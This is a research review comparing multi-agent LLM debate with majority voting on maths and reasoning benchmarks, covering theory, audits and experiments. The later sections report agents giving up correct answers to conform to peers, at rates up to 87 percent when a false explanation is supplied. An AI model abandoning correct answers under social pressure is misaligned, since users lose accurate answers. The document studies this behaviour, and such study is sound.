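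Across the audit, multi-agent systems trailed votes and other matched baselines by an average of 4.2 points and did not beat them in 74 percent of comparisons. In 123 cases, a system beat a single attempt and the study also reported a vote. The system did not beat the vote in 53 of those cases. The audit also covers methods other than debate and subjects other than mathematics. It includes 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues on software and command-line tasks, with equal limits on the number of steps, in which the multi-agent systems also trailed by 4.2 points.

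These averages don't give the success rate of debate in general. Six of the nine studies set out to check earlier claims sceptically, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the nine rather than sampling the literature. The nine also include Zhang's study and *Debate or Vote*, so the audit's evidence partly overlaps with theirs.

Another experiment tested debate on a task where communication should help. Each of five agents received only part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates, so no agent could answer reliably alone. Debate scored 18.2 percent, and a 30-call vote with nearly the same token budget scored 1.0 percent. Both scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, while one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 percent using a small fraction of the tokens. In a maths debate, every agent normally gets the whole problem, so the agents can share different attempts at solving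 it but have no private evidence to share.

### Recovering a correct minority

A vote wastes a correct answer whenever a wrong one is more popular, as in the coat problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, measured how often this happens. They define recoverable headroom as the share of problems where at least one agent's first answer is right but the majority answer is wrong. Debate's gain over a vote on the first answers then has three parts:

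gain = minority answers recovered + new correct answers − correct majorities lost

In one set of experiments, four agents answered each problem and then debated for up to five rounds. Across five benchmarks, three of them collections of competition problems, the vote on the first answers was right 76.1 percent of the time on average, and at least one agent was right 84.0 percent of the time. Choosing the right answer whenever an agent had it would therefore have added 7.9 points. After three rounds of debate, the vote was right 78.4 percent of the time, a gain of 2.3 points. By the fifth round, the agents were unanimous on 96 percent of problems, and the share of problems where at least one agent was right had fallen to 79.3 percent. Most of the remaining room for improvement had disappeared because agents dropped correct minority answers.

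The gain of about 2 points is evidence that the exchange had an effect. Zhao and colleagues also applied their final selection step directly to the first answers, which added only 0.4 points, so selection alone can't explain the gain. However, the debate had made 16 model calls by its third round, and the comparison is with only four attempts. Their main test compared debate with a vote over 20 attempts, using two small open models. The following scores are for that test's two mathematical benchmarks, AMC 12 (a multiple-choice contest for high-school students, 739 problems) and part of MATH (300 problems).

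| Model and benchmark | Vote of 20 (%) | Plain debate (%) | Debate, selected agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AMC 12 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 92.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, AMC 12 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Plain debate beat the vote in one of the four comparisons. The paper's headline average with Qwen is higher for debate, at 74.8 percent against 71.6 for the vote, but it gives equal weight to eight question sets of very different sizes. One set of 60 questions on moral judgement, where debate scored 50 percent and the vote 30, accounts for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap.

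The selected agents in the last column were chosen to give more varied first answers. Zhao and colleagues made several hundred slightly different copies of a model by adding small random changes to its parameters, then chose four that complemented one another on practice questions. The four copies with the best individual scores tend to solve and miss the same problems. Over five repeats of the experiment with shared settings, the complementary teams averaged 1 to 2 points more than plain debate. On the mathematics in the table, the Qwen teams scored slightly higher than the vote, but the OLMo teams scored 3 to 4 points lower. The cost per problem excludes building the pool of copies, which took up to about 110 hours of GPU time per benchmark.

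More variety only helps if the agents can identify the correct proposal. On MATH, OLMo teams had a correct minority answer to recover on between 3 and 6 percent of problems, yet every team scored lower after debate than a vote on its own first answers. But on multiple-choice science and academic questions, Zhao and colleagues found that right arguments moved both models further towards the correct answer than wrong arguments of equal length, even with the stated answers removed from peers' reasoning. That sensitivity to correct reasoning wasn't strong enough to make debate reliably better than voting.

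### A team that learned how to work together

The strongest result in favour of collaboration comes from a more elaborate system. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had a team of three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3) work out its own protocols on 15 problems from the 2024 AIME. The team started with an ordinary debate. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcripts and results and proposed changes to the roles, the order of discussion, and who took part in each phase. If the team solved the original problem with a new protocol, it tried that protocol on five others. The researchers kept ten protocols that worked well together and made no further changes.

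Some of these protocols are more like a careful seminar than a debate. In one, each agent has to name a specific step in another agent's solution and say whether it is verified, questionable or wrong. In another, o3-mini and Claude recalculate DeepSeek's disputed steps without DeepSeek taking part. The team runs all ten protocols on every new problem, producing up to ten written solutions. Then o3-mini checks each solution for errors and chooses one.

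| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one attempt | 64.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 71.1 | 48.8 |
| Ordinary debate, same three models | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.3 | 30.3 | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Vote of ten, one model | 75.8 | 44.4 | 53.4 | 31.9 | 71.5 | 55.4 |
| Ten protocols, three copies of o3-mini | 66.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 36.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
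| Ten protocols, o3-mini playing every role | 74.0 | 43.3 | 68.5 | 39.4 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Ten protocols, mixed team | 84.7 | 60.8 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Ordinary debate among the three models did worse than ten votes from one of them, in line with the sceptical studies. The learned protocols did much better, but comparing them with ten votes is unfair because they involve 68 turns of discussion per problem, plus the first solutions, the final write-ups and the judge. The closest comparison is with o3-mini playing every role, at approximately the team's total budget. The mixed team beat it by 8 points on average.

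That lead was 17.5 points on the 2025 AIME, less than one problem on the 2026 AIME, and zero on HMMT. The 2024 AIME has only 15 test problems because the other 15 were used for training. Over all 108 contest problems, the lead is seven or eight problems. On the physics problems, o3-mini working alone scored below a single attempt by Claude, so the control used the weaker model for that subject. The advantage is probably real, but 8 points is a rough estimate of its size.

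Pappu and colleagues also compared the team of models with a stricter baseline, a hypothetical perfect selector that returns the right answer whenever at least one of the three models finds it in a single attempt. This selector would score 59.0 percent. The team scored higher, so it must have found answers that were missing from those three attempts. But extra attempts can also find such answers. On the 2024 AIME, a vote among ten attempts by o3-mini alone scored 75.8 percent, above the selector's 73.3. On the 2026 AIME, o3-mini playing every role beat the selector by more than 10 points.

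The transcripts give better evidence that discussion can produce a solution that none of the models had at first. One HMMT problem reduces to counting the divisors of 2⁴ · 3³ · 5² · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 · 19 · 23, and all three models initially got it wrong. During the discussion, o3-mini found this factorisation but counted only five primes with exponent 1. DeepSeek pointed out that there are six, which doubles the result to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁶ = 3840, and Claude checked the exponents. The study didn't test whether another few dozen independent attempts would also have found this answer.

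### Demonstrability

DeepSeek's correction worked because the others could check it immediately. Psychologists who study human groups call this demonstrability, the extent to which a group can tell correct from incorrect reasoning once someone presents it. The coat problem is highly demonstrable because one line of arithmetic rules out the wrong answer.

A problem from the 2026 AIME is a similar example. Two of the three models answered 32 because they had included arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and decrease, although the sequence had to contain 24. Claude had the right answer, 178, and pointed out that a decreasing sequence would reach 24 only at a negative position. Both of the other models then switched to 178, whereas a vote on the first answers would have returned 32.

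Pappu and colleagues tested whether demonstrability predicts how much a team gains. For each benchmark, they paired a correct solution from the team with an incorrect one and showed both to ten small models from outside the team, swapping the order to cancel any preference for the first or second. A benchmark's demonstrability is the share of choices that went to the correct solution, so guessing would give 50 percent. The bottom three benchmarks in the table, which cover science, general knowledge and logic, come from a second team that used different models and protocols.

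| Benchmark | Demonstrability (%) | Gain over best member (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 68.7 | 29.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.9 | 20.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 20.3 |
| HMMT 2026 | 51.9 | 13.1 |
| TheoremQA physics | 42.3 | 6.1 |
| BBEH (logic) | 53.7 | 10.7 |
| GPQA | 53.4 | 7.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.7 | 2.7 |

The benchmarks rank in nearly the same order in both columns. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement using the difference between each benchmark's two ranks. The squared differences for the eight benchmarks add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 8/(8 × 63) = 0.90. If the orders were unrelated, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur about once in 200 tries. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out.

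Eight points are weak evidence, however. Even if they were independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the correlation would run from about 0.5 to 0.98. They aren't independent, because three of them are AIME contests from different years, attempted by the same team with the same protocols. Leaving out one benchmark at a time doesn't address this, since at least two AIME years always remain. Combining the three years into a single point lowers the correlation to 0.77 and raises the chance of seeing one that strong by luck to about 10 percent.

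The demonstrability scores are also close together. The scores for HMMT and MMLU-Pro differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and swapping their ranks would lower the correlation to 0.81. Seven of the eight scores are within 8 points of what guessing would produce, and on the physics problems the panel preferred the wrong solution more often than the right one. The panel included GPT-3.5 Turbo and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the team's own models wouldn't necessarily fail to recognise a good solution when the panel did.

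A simpler explanation is that a team can gain more where its best member fails more often. The best member's error rate alone has a rank correlation of 0.76 with the same gains. Demonstrability and the error rate may each explain part of the gains, but eight benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations.

The correct answers that teams found but failed to choose support the idea more directly. On science, knowledge and logic, at least one of the second team's candidate solutions was correct for 87.9 percent of problems, but the team's final answer was correct for only 72.8 percent. Some of those correct candidates may be lucky guesses, since many of the questions are multiple-choice. In mathematics and physics, the figures were 75.2 and 66.7 percent. Difficulty recognising a right answer limited the team's results in both cases, and more so outside mathematics.

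### What mixing different models adds

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and neither a vote nor a debate can easily correct a mistake that every agent makes. Different models may fail on different problems. Zhang and colleagues let each agent pick a model at random for every response and reported that this improved all the debate methods they tried. When Pappu and colleagues replaced a team of different models with three copies of o3-mini, the average score fell from 66.7 to 56.0 percent. That drop may overstate the value of mixing models, because the original team had developed its protocols around its own members' habits.

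But a vote can also use different models, so researchers need to compare a mixed debate with a mixed vote to find out what the exchange itself contributes. Ferreira and colleagues did this for 80 teams of three models. Each team debated for three rounds, and each model also gave three independent answers, for a vote among nine answers. Averaged over the same four tasks, debate scored 88.4 percent and the vote 89.4 percent. The vote's lead was statistically significant and appeared again on a second set of problems. On GSM8K, the vote led by 1.1 points.

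Mixing different models helped weak ones. On knowledge questions, some teams scored at least 10 points above their best member. In those cases, debate beat the best member by an average of 13.5 points and voting beat it by 16.4, so the benefit came from pooling the models' answers. But variety did not make up for weak members. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 percent in debate, while teams of three weak models averaged 75.6 percent. Debate significantly beat voting only in the all-strong teams, by 0.4 points.

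The findings on small models and on the self-organising team may not conflict. Pappu and colleagues used stronger models, harder problems, specially developed protocols, and a judge that checked written solutions instead of counting answers. Any of these could make discussion more useful. However, they didn't compare their team with a large pool of independent attempts by the same three models, with o3-mini choosing among them, so part of the 8-point lead could come from using three different models and a good selection step rather than from the discussion.

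## Why can exchanging answers leave accuracy unchanged?

*Debate or Vote* offers a mathematical explanation for the near ties between debate and voting. It models a debate as a process in which agents count one another's answers. It proves that, under a symmetry condition, each agent is on average exactly as likely to be right after the exchange as before it. This is true for any number of rounds, even if most agents are right at the start.

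### Debate as counting

In the model, an agent's belief about a problem is a list of positive weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. The random draw stands for sampling. (Formally, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of probabilities from it, then draws an answer using those probabilities.)

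After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to each answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Nothing else changes the weights, so a careful solution adds no more weight than a guess.

Suppose agent A in the coat problem starts with a weight of 3 on 100, the right answer, and 2 on 96. It answers 100 and then reads two solutions that end in 96. Its weights become 4 and 4, so its probability of answering correctly falls from 0.6 to 0.5. This calculation does not use the line of arithmetic that refutes 96.

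### Why the expected belief stays the same

Suppose that all three agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each answer is right with probability 0.6, so the expected number of right answers in the round is 1.8. An agent's expected weight on the right answer rises from 3 to 4.8, while its total weight rises from 5 to 8. Its expected belief in the right answer is 4.8/8, which is still 0.6. If agents counted only their two peers' answers, it would be 4.2/7, also 0.6.

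The general proof works the same way. Let an agent have total weight S and belief p in the right answer, so that pS of its weight is on that answer, and let it count n answers. Its total weight becomes S + n, whatever the answers are. The expected number of right answers is the sum of the beliefs of the agents that gave them. The symmetry condition says that the average of those beliefs equals the agent's own belief p, so their sum is np. Therefore:

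expected new belief = (pS + np)/(S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

The condition holds when identical agents all read one another's answers, as in the standard debate. They start with the same weights and count the same answers, so their beliefs stay equal. The condition can fail when each agent reads only some of the others' answers, because their beliefs then diverge.

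When agents differ in ability, their individual expected beliefs can change while the group's average stays the same. For example, if three agents start with beliefs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, each with a total weight of 5, their expected beliefs after one exchange are about 0.79, 0.60 and 0.41. The weakest agent gains as much as the strongest loses, so the average remains 0.6.

### What happens to the vote

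A constant average doesn't mean that nothing happens in a debate. With three agents that start at 0.6, one exchange has four possible outcomes:

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.750 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.500 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.375 |

The average of the last column, weighted by probability, is 0.6. Lucky first answers raise the accuracy of all three agents, and unlucky ones lower it.

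This shared luck slightly weakens the vote. A vote among the three first answers is right 64.8 percent of the time. In this model, the vote's accuracy falls to 64.2 percent after one exchange and 63.9 percent after two. By then the agents have produced nine answers, and a vote among nine independent answers would be right 73.3 percent of the time.

### Copying

The vote weakens faster when agents simply copy one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models agents that answer independently at first and then, in each round, copy a peer with a fixed probability. Copying doesn't change an agent's accuracy on average, because a randomly chosen peer is as likely to be right as the agent itself. But it makes the agents' errors correlated. After t rounds, counting the first answers as round one, the correlation between two agents' answers is

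ρ = 1 − (1 − c)^(t − 1)

where c is the chance, in each round, that two agents' answers come to derive from the same earlier answer. The correlation approaches 1 as the rounds go on, and the vote becomes no more accurate than one agent.

For example, suppose three agents each answer independently and are right with probability 0.6, and in every exchange each agent copies a random peer's answer half the time. After one exchange, the agents still hold three separately produced answers with probability 1/4, and the vote is then right 64.8 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least two agents hold an answer that came from the same agent. That answer wins the vote and is right 60 percent of the time. The vote is therefore right 61.2 percent of the time after one exchange and 60.3 percent after two.

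A common measure of this loss is the effective number of agents, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between their votes. With a correlation of 0.25, nine agents are equivalent to 9/3 = 3 independent ones. The formula is based on the variance of the average vote, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. Copying could help explain why Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debating agents were unanimously wrong so much more often than independent ones.

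### What the experiments found

*Debate or Vote* tested five copies of each of two small models on seven benchmarks, two of them mathematical (100 arithmetic expressions and 300 GSM8K problems). In the table, the vote is among the agents' first answers, and the debate scores are from votes after two and five rounds of revision.

| Model and task | One attempt (%) | Vote (%) | Debate, two rounds (%) | Debate, five rounds (%) |
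|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 78.0 |

Debate did worse in these experiments than the theorem suggests. It lowers the vote's accuracy by about a point in the counting model, but here the drop was between 4 and 32 points. After five rounds, the Qwen agents were less accurate than a single attempt on both tasks.

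The paper also describes the average accuracy of individual agents as "essentially flat" across rounds. This fits four of Qwen's seven benchmarks, where accuracy moved by about a point or less between the first and fifth rounds. On the other three, it fell from 77.4 to 72.9 percent on GSM8K, from 54.0 to 49.4 on arithmetic, and from 49.4 to 40.5 on formal logic.

The series also seems to begin after the first exchange, which would leave out the largest change. Its first figure for arithmetic, 54.0 percent, is far below the 81.4 percent for a single attempt. Agents that were right only 54 percent of the time would also be unlikely to produce a vote that was right 99 percent of the time. It isn't clear why accuracy would fall so far, but the limit of 512 tokens per response may have cut off agents that wrote at length about their peers' solutions.

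Even if average accuracy did not change at all, that would be weak support for the theorem, which applies to each problem separately. If agents drift towards the majority answer, they improve on easy problems and get worse on hard ones, and the two effects can cancel out across a benchmark.

A more direct test reran the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point. On formal logic questions, the agents' average accuracy in the reruns was between 0.5 points lower and 2.3 points higher than in the previous round. This is close to no change, but the questions were multiple-choice and each agent read only some of the other agents' responses.

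The researchers also found that the way a program extracts the final answers can reverse the result. On GSM8K with Qwen, debate scored 75.3 percent and the vote 67.0 percent under the extraction method of Du and colleagues. When the agents had to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and the vote 94.0 percent. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read.

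### Giving more weight to confident answers

The theorem assumes that every answer adds the same weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by having each agent state its confidence, which determines how much weight its answer adds. If agents tend to state higher confidence in right answers, the expected belief in the right answer rises.

Suppose the three agents with weights of 3 and 2 attach a confidence of 0.9 to right answers and 0.5 to wrong ones. After one exchange, their expected belief rises from 0.600 to 0.636. The proof in the paper is slightly too general, because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. The result can fail if confidence is barely higher for right answers and varies much more among right answers than among wrong ones. It holds when the difference in confidence is clear, as in this example.

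Ordinary models don't satisfy the condition well. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one on hard questions. The figure was about 58 percent for a small Qwen model and 64 percent for a small Llama model, compared with 50 percent by chance. After the team trained the models to state their confidence more accurately, both figures rose to about 75 percent.

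The team also trained the agents to use one another's confidence. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen's debate score from 84.7 to 91.0 percent and Llama's from 85.0 to 88.2 percent. Voting scored 90.8 percent with Qwen and 87.0 percent with Llama, so debate's advantage was small, even though the training had included GSM8K problems and each debate ran for five rounds.

In mathematics, confidence is a poor substitute for checking. An agent that treats a percentage increase and an equal percentage decrease as cancelling out may report as much confidence in 96 as another agent reports in 100. Confidence helps most when an agent reports that it is low because it guessed or lost track of a calculation.

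Zhu and colleagues also tried starting each debate with the five most varied of ten answers. This raised the share of Qwen's debates with at least one correct first answer from 79 to 91 percent, but it did not change the counting rule.

### Reading solutions as evidence

In the counting model, agents learn only the final answer from a solution. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) in which agents treat the whole response as evidence about an underlying idea, or latent concept. In the coat problem, one concept is that the 20 percent cut applies to the raised price, and another is that the two percentages cancel.

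An agent that reasons this way multiplies its initial odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. Suppose it starts with even odds. A's solution is 20 times as likely to come from the correct concept as from the mistaken one, because its equation fits the problem so well. The solutions of B and C are each three times as likely to come from the mistaken concept. The odds become 20 to 9 in favour of the correct concept, a probability of about 69 percent, so A's solution outweighs the other two combined.

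Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a vote on the first answers if at least one agent starts with such a solution, which they call a correct seed, and some further conditions hold. A correct seed always helps compared with having none, but it isn't always enough. If A's solution were only four times as likely under the correct concept as under the mistaken one, the odds would be 4 to 9 and the belief in the correct concept 31 percent. That is far better than the 4 percent that would result if A had made the same mistake as B and C, but the mistaken concept would still win.

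The assumption of correct seeds is realistic in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found that on many problems where the majority vote was wrong, a minority of the answers were right, and a written derivation can be much stronger evidence than a bare answer. The independence assumption is less realistic. It requires that, once the concept is given, an agent's response doesn't depend on the problem's wording or on earlier messages. But copies of one model often make the same mistake for the same reason, and after the first round they have also read the same text.

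An agent can give the majority too much influence if it counts a repeated mistake as separate evidence. If C's solution repeats B's mistake, it adds no new evidence, so the agent should count the two solutions as one. In the weaker version of the example, the odds would then be 4 to 3 in favour of the correct concept instead of 9 to 4 against it.

Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems describe different situations, since debate is neutral when agents are interchangeable but can help when one of them has a better solution. But debate among unequal agents doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the earlier example, the strongest agent's expected belief fell from 0.9 to 0.79 because it gave its weaker peers' answers the same weight as its own.

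### Checking the work

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every agent reads the same problem, messages cannot give a perfect reasoner any new information. Real models can still benefit from a message because it may contain a calculation they didn't do, or one they can check more easily than produce.

Liu and colleagues add this kind of checking to the counting model. After reading the other solutions, an agent adds m units of weight based on its own private critique, as well as w units for each of the n answers it counts. Let δ be the expected critique weight on the right answer minus mp, the amount it would receive if the critique merely followed the agent's current belief. Under the same symmetry condition as before:

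expected new belief = p + δ/(S + m + wn)

The belief stays the same on average if δ is zero, and rises if the critique favours the truth, making δ positive. For the agents with weights of 3 and 2, if each critique adds 2 units, of which 1.6 go to the right answer on average, then δ = 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. With w = 1, the expected belief rises by 0.4/10, from 0.60 to 0.64. If δ stays the same, the next exchange adds only 0.4/15, or less than 0.03, because each new message matters less as the agent accumulates weight. The agents' answers also become more correlated. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then stall or decline.

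The theorem doesn't show that models' critiques favour the truth. If only 1 of the 2 units went to the right answer, δ would be −0.2 and the expected belief would fall to 0.58. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to solve problems alone. The table shows how five agents' answers and their vote changed after one exchange.

| Benchmark | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Change in agent accuracy (points) | Change in vote (points) |
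|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 7.5 | 5.8 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 3.5 | 8.5 | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.3 | 4.7 | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

Agent accuracy rose on the three contests and by 2.0 points on average, but the vote gained only 0.1 points on average. On every benchmark, the vote's change in accuracy was about 2 points worse than the agents'. We would expect this if the exchange made agents somewhat more accurate but also made their errors more alike. The contests are small, so the individual figures are uncertain.

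Agents may become more accurate partly by adopting the majority's answer without checking it. If three agents are each independently right with probability 0.6 and all adopt the majority's answer, each becomes right 64.8 percent of the time, while the majority vote's accuracy stays at 64.8 percent. On AMC 2023, however, agents' accuracy seems to have risen from about 72 to 77 percent, above the first vote's 73 percent, so following the majority can't explain all of the increase.

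The loss on MATH500 shows that agents don't always check their answers when they can. In one problem, they had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k) to 2k + 2. They could have tested an answer by substituting a number for k, but more agents moved to a wrong answer as the debate went on. These agents used a version of the model that Liu and colleagues had trained on debates, and the training had improved its revisions overall.

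Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how reliable a check must be to prevent such losses. As in the earlier break-even example, suppose each exchange corrects 20 percent of the wrong answers and makes 5 percent of the right ones wrong. Accuracy then moves towards 80 percent, so agents that start at 60 percent improve, while agents that start at 90 percent get worse.

Suppose a checker must approve each change, and it approves 90 percent of the good changes. If the agents are 90 percent accurate, the exchange then raises accuracy only if the checker approves fewer than 40 percent of the bad changes. A proof checker such as Lean easily meets this standard when the theorem is stated correctly. Contest problems with short answers have no such checker, although substituting the answer back into the problem can sometimes reveal an error.

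## When an agent changes its answer, did its peers persuade it?

Suppose agent B in the coat problem first answers 96, reads A's solution, and then answers 100. A's equation may have persuaded B, but B might also have changed its answer on a second try without seeing A's solution. A count of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes includes both cases, so it can't show how many changes the peers caused.

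To test whether peers caused the change, researchers also give the agent a second try without showing it their solutions. The program returns to the point just after B's first answer and runs the next step twice, once with A's solution in the prompt and once with only a request to reconsider. If B changes its answer to 100 only with A's solution in the prompt, that is evidence of persuasion. If B changes to 100 both times, A's solution probably wasn't necessary.

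### How often agents change their answers alone

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where mathematics is one of 14 subject categories. The analysis covers 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, or 5,200 answers. Each agent continued from its first answer in three separate runs. In one, it saw only its own earlier answer, without the reasoning, and a request to reconsider. In another, it also saw the other four agents' answers. In the third, it saw their answers and their reasoning.

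The agents changed 37.0 percent of their answers with no information from peers. They changed 46.9 percent when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6 percent when they saw the reasoning too. Without the no-information run as a control, the whole 50.6 percent might look like an effect of debate.

Subtracting the rate of change without peers from the rate with peers doesn't give the number of persuaded agents, because peers can also keep an agent from changing its answer. Of the 1,923 answers that changed in the run without peers, 581 stayed the same when the agent saw its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues therefore looked at the 3,277 answers that had not changed without peers. When agents saw only their peers' answers, they switched 960 of these, or 29.3 percent, to an answer a peer had given. They switched another 487 to a peer's answer only when they could also read the peers' reasoning.

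On the mathematics questions, agents changed 46.6 percent of their answers without seeing their peers' answers, the highest rate of any subject. This may be because the prompt left out their earlier working, so they had to redo the calculation. Of the answers that were stable without peers, 28.7 percent changed when agents saw their peers' answers, close to the rate across all subjects.

The control's weakness is that it ran only once for each answer. GPT-4o's answers can vary between runs, even at temperature 0. When Hao and colleagues asked it 198 GPQA questions three times each with identical prompts, 22.4 percent of the pairs of answers disagreed. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of changing its answer on any second try, whatever its peers do. It will keep its answer in the control but change it in the run with peers 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent of the time, which could be mistaken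 for persuasion. This probably explains some of the 960 cases, and repeating the control several times would show roughly how many.

The rate also depends on the prompt's wording and the model. On GPQA, a request to "answer this question again" changed 8.8 percent of answers, while a request to "reconsider" changed 16.7 percent. On the disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers when working alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8 percent when it saw its peers' answers, so seeing them made it less likely to change its own. Each debate experiment therefore needs its own control.

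### Which changes helped

| When the answer changed | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only with peers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only with peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Corrections outnumbered new errors by 275 among the answers that changed without peers, but by only 34 in the other two rows combined. In every row, about a third of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

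Peers often had no correct answer to offer. Of the 1,811 wrong answers that stayed the same without peers, 49 percent came from agents whose peers were all wrong too, and only 11 percent came from agents with a majority of correct peers. Hao and colleagues therefore counted beneficial adoption only where at least one peer was right, and adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's own answer. By this measure, agents that saw only answers adopted a correct one 33.1 percent of the time and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one 24.4 percent of the time.

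With reasoning, these rates rose to 40.4 and 32.1 percent. The explanations made agents more willing to adopt both right and wrong answers, but the gap between the two rates stayed at about 8 points. Zhao and colleagues found that correct arguments persuaded models more than incorrect ones of equal length, so sound reasoning may have an effect too small to show up here.

A further experiment by Hao and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that peers' answers cause an agent to change its own. They took 250 questions on which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it when it reconsidered alone. They then chose the four peers' answers themselves and showed the agent those answers without any reasoning.

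| Correct peers out of four | Agents that then answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 89.2 |

Only the peers' answers differed between these runs, so those answers must account for the increase. The agents had no argument to assess, and the last two steps also changed which answer had the most support. When no peer was correct, 5.6 percent of the agents still reached the right answer. They can't have adopted it from a peer, so a control that runs only once misses some changes that peers didn't cause.

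An agent that changes its answer after seeing its peers' answers may be responding to the answers themselves, regardless of who gave them. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* with six small open models, mostly on multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and logic. The models gave up 10.3 percent of their correct answers when asked to double-check, and 19.7 percent after six lines of neutral reminders. When the six lines instead stated a wrong answer, with no speaker named, the models gave up 66.5 percent. A control without peers removes both the speakers and their answers, so it can't show which of the two caused a change.

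### Wrong answers with explanations

Hao and colleagues also tested whether a bad explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive. They used 500 cases from 100 questions, chosen because agents had seemed likely to give up a correct answer on them. The prompt presented the correct answer as the agent's own earlier answer and showed a wrong answer from one invented peer.

The peer's message gave the wrong answer alone or with one of three additions: a claim that it was correct, a generic paragraph that could fit any question, or a plausible but false explanation specific to the question. For the coat problem, a peer giving the generic paragraph would say that 96 suits the overall context, and one giving the false explanation would say that equal percentages cancel. The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer.

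| Peer's message | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic paragraph | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Specific false explanation | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with a specific explanation than with a generic one, by 9 to 25 points. Compared with a bare claim, a generic explanation made GPT-4o more likely to switch but DeepSeek less likely. The specific explanations were about 100 tokens longer than the generic ones, so length may explain part of their greater effect.

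These rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary debate, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Another reason is that in 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o's real first answer had been the same wrong one the peer defended, so it was returning to its own answer. The peer's message still mattered. In another version of the test, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer in 8.2 percent of cases without a peer and in 63.6 percent after seeing only a peer's answer.

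### More accurate agents, the same vote

On the disputed questions, the agents' average accuracy was 36.9 percent at first, 42.2 percent after they reconsidered alone and 45.9 percent after they read their peers' answers and reasoning. But the majority vote was no more accurate after the agents read their peers' work than after they reconsidered alone. Across all 4,900 questions, it scored 77.35 percent in both cases, up from 76.22 percent on the first answers. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' work turned 107 group answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

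The exchange used 7,019 tokens per question, 57 percent more than the 4,469 used by reconsidering alone. The 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy is 0.59 points either way. But agents took a second turn on only about a fifth of the questions, so a difference of almost 3 points on those questions would fit the data. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in contest mathematics.

### Telling agents to hold their ground

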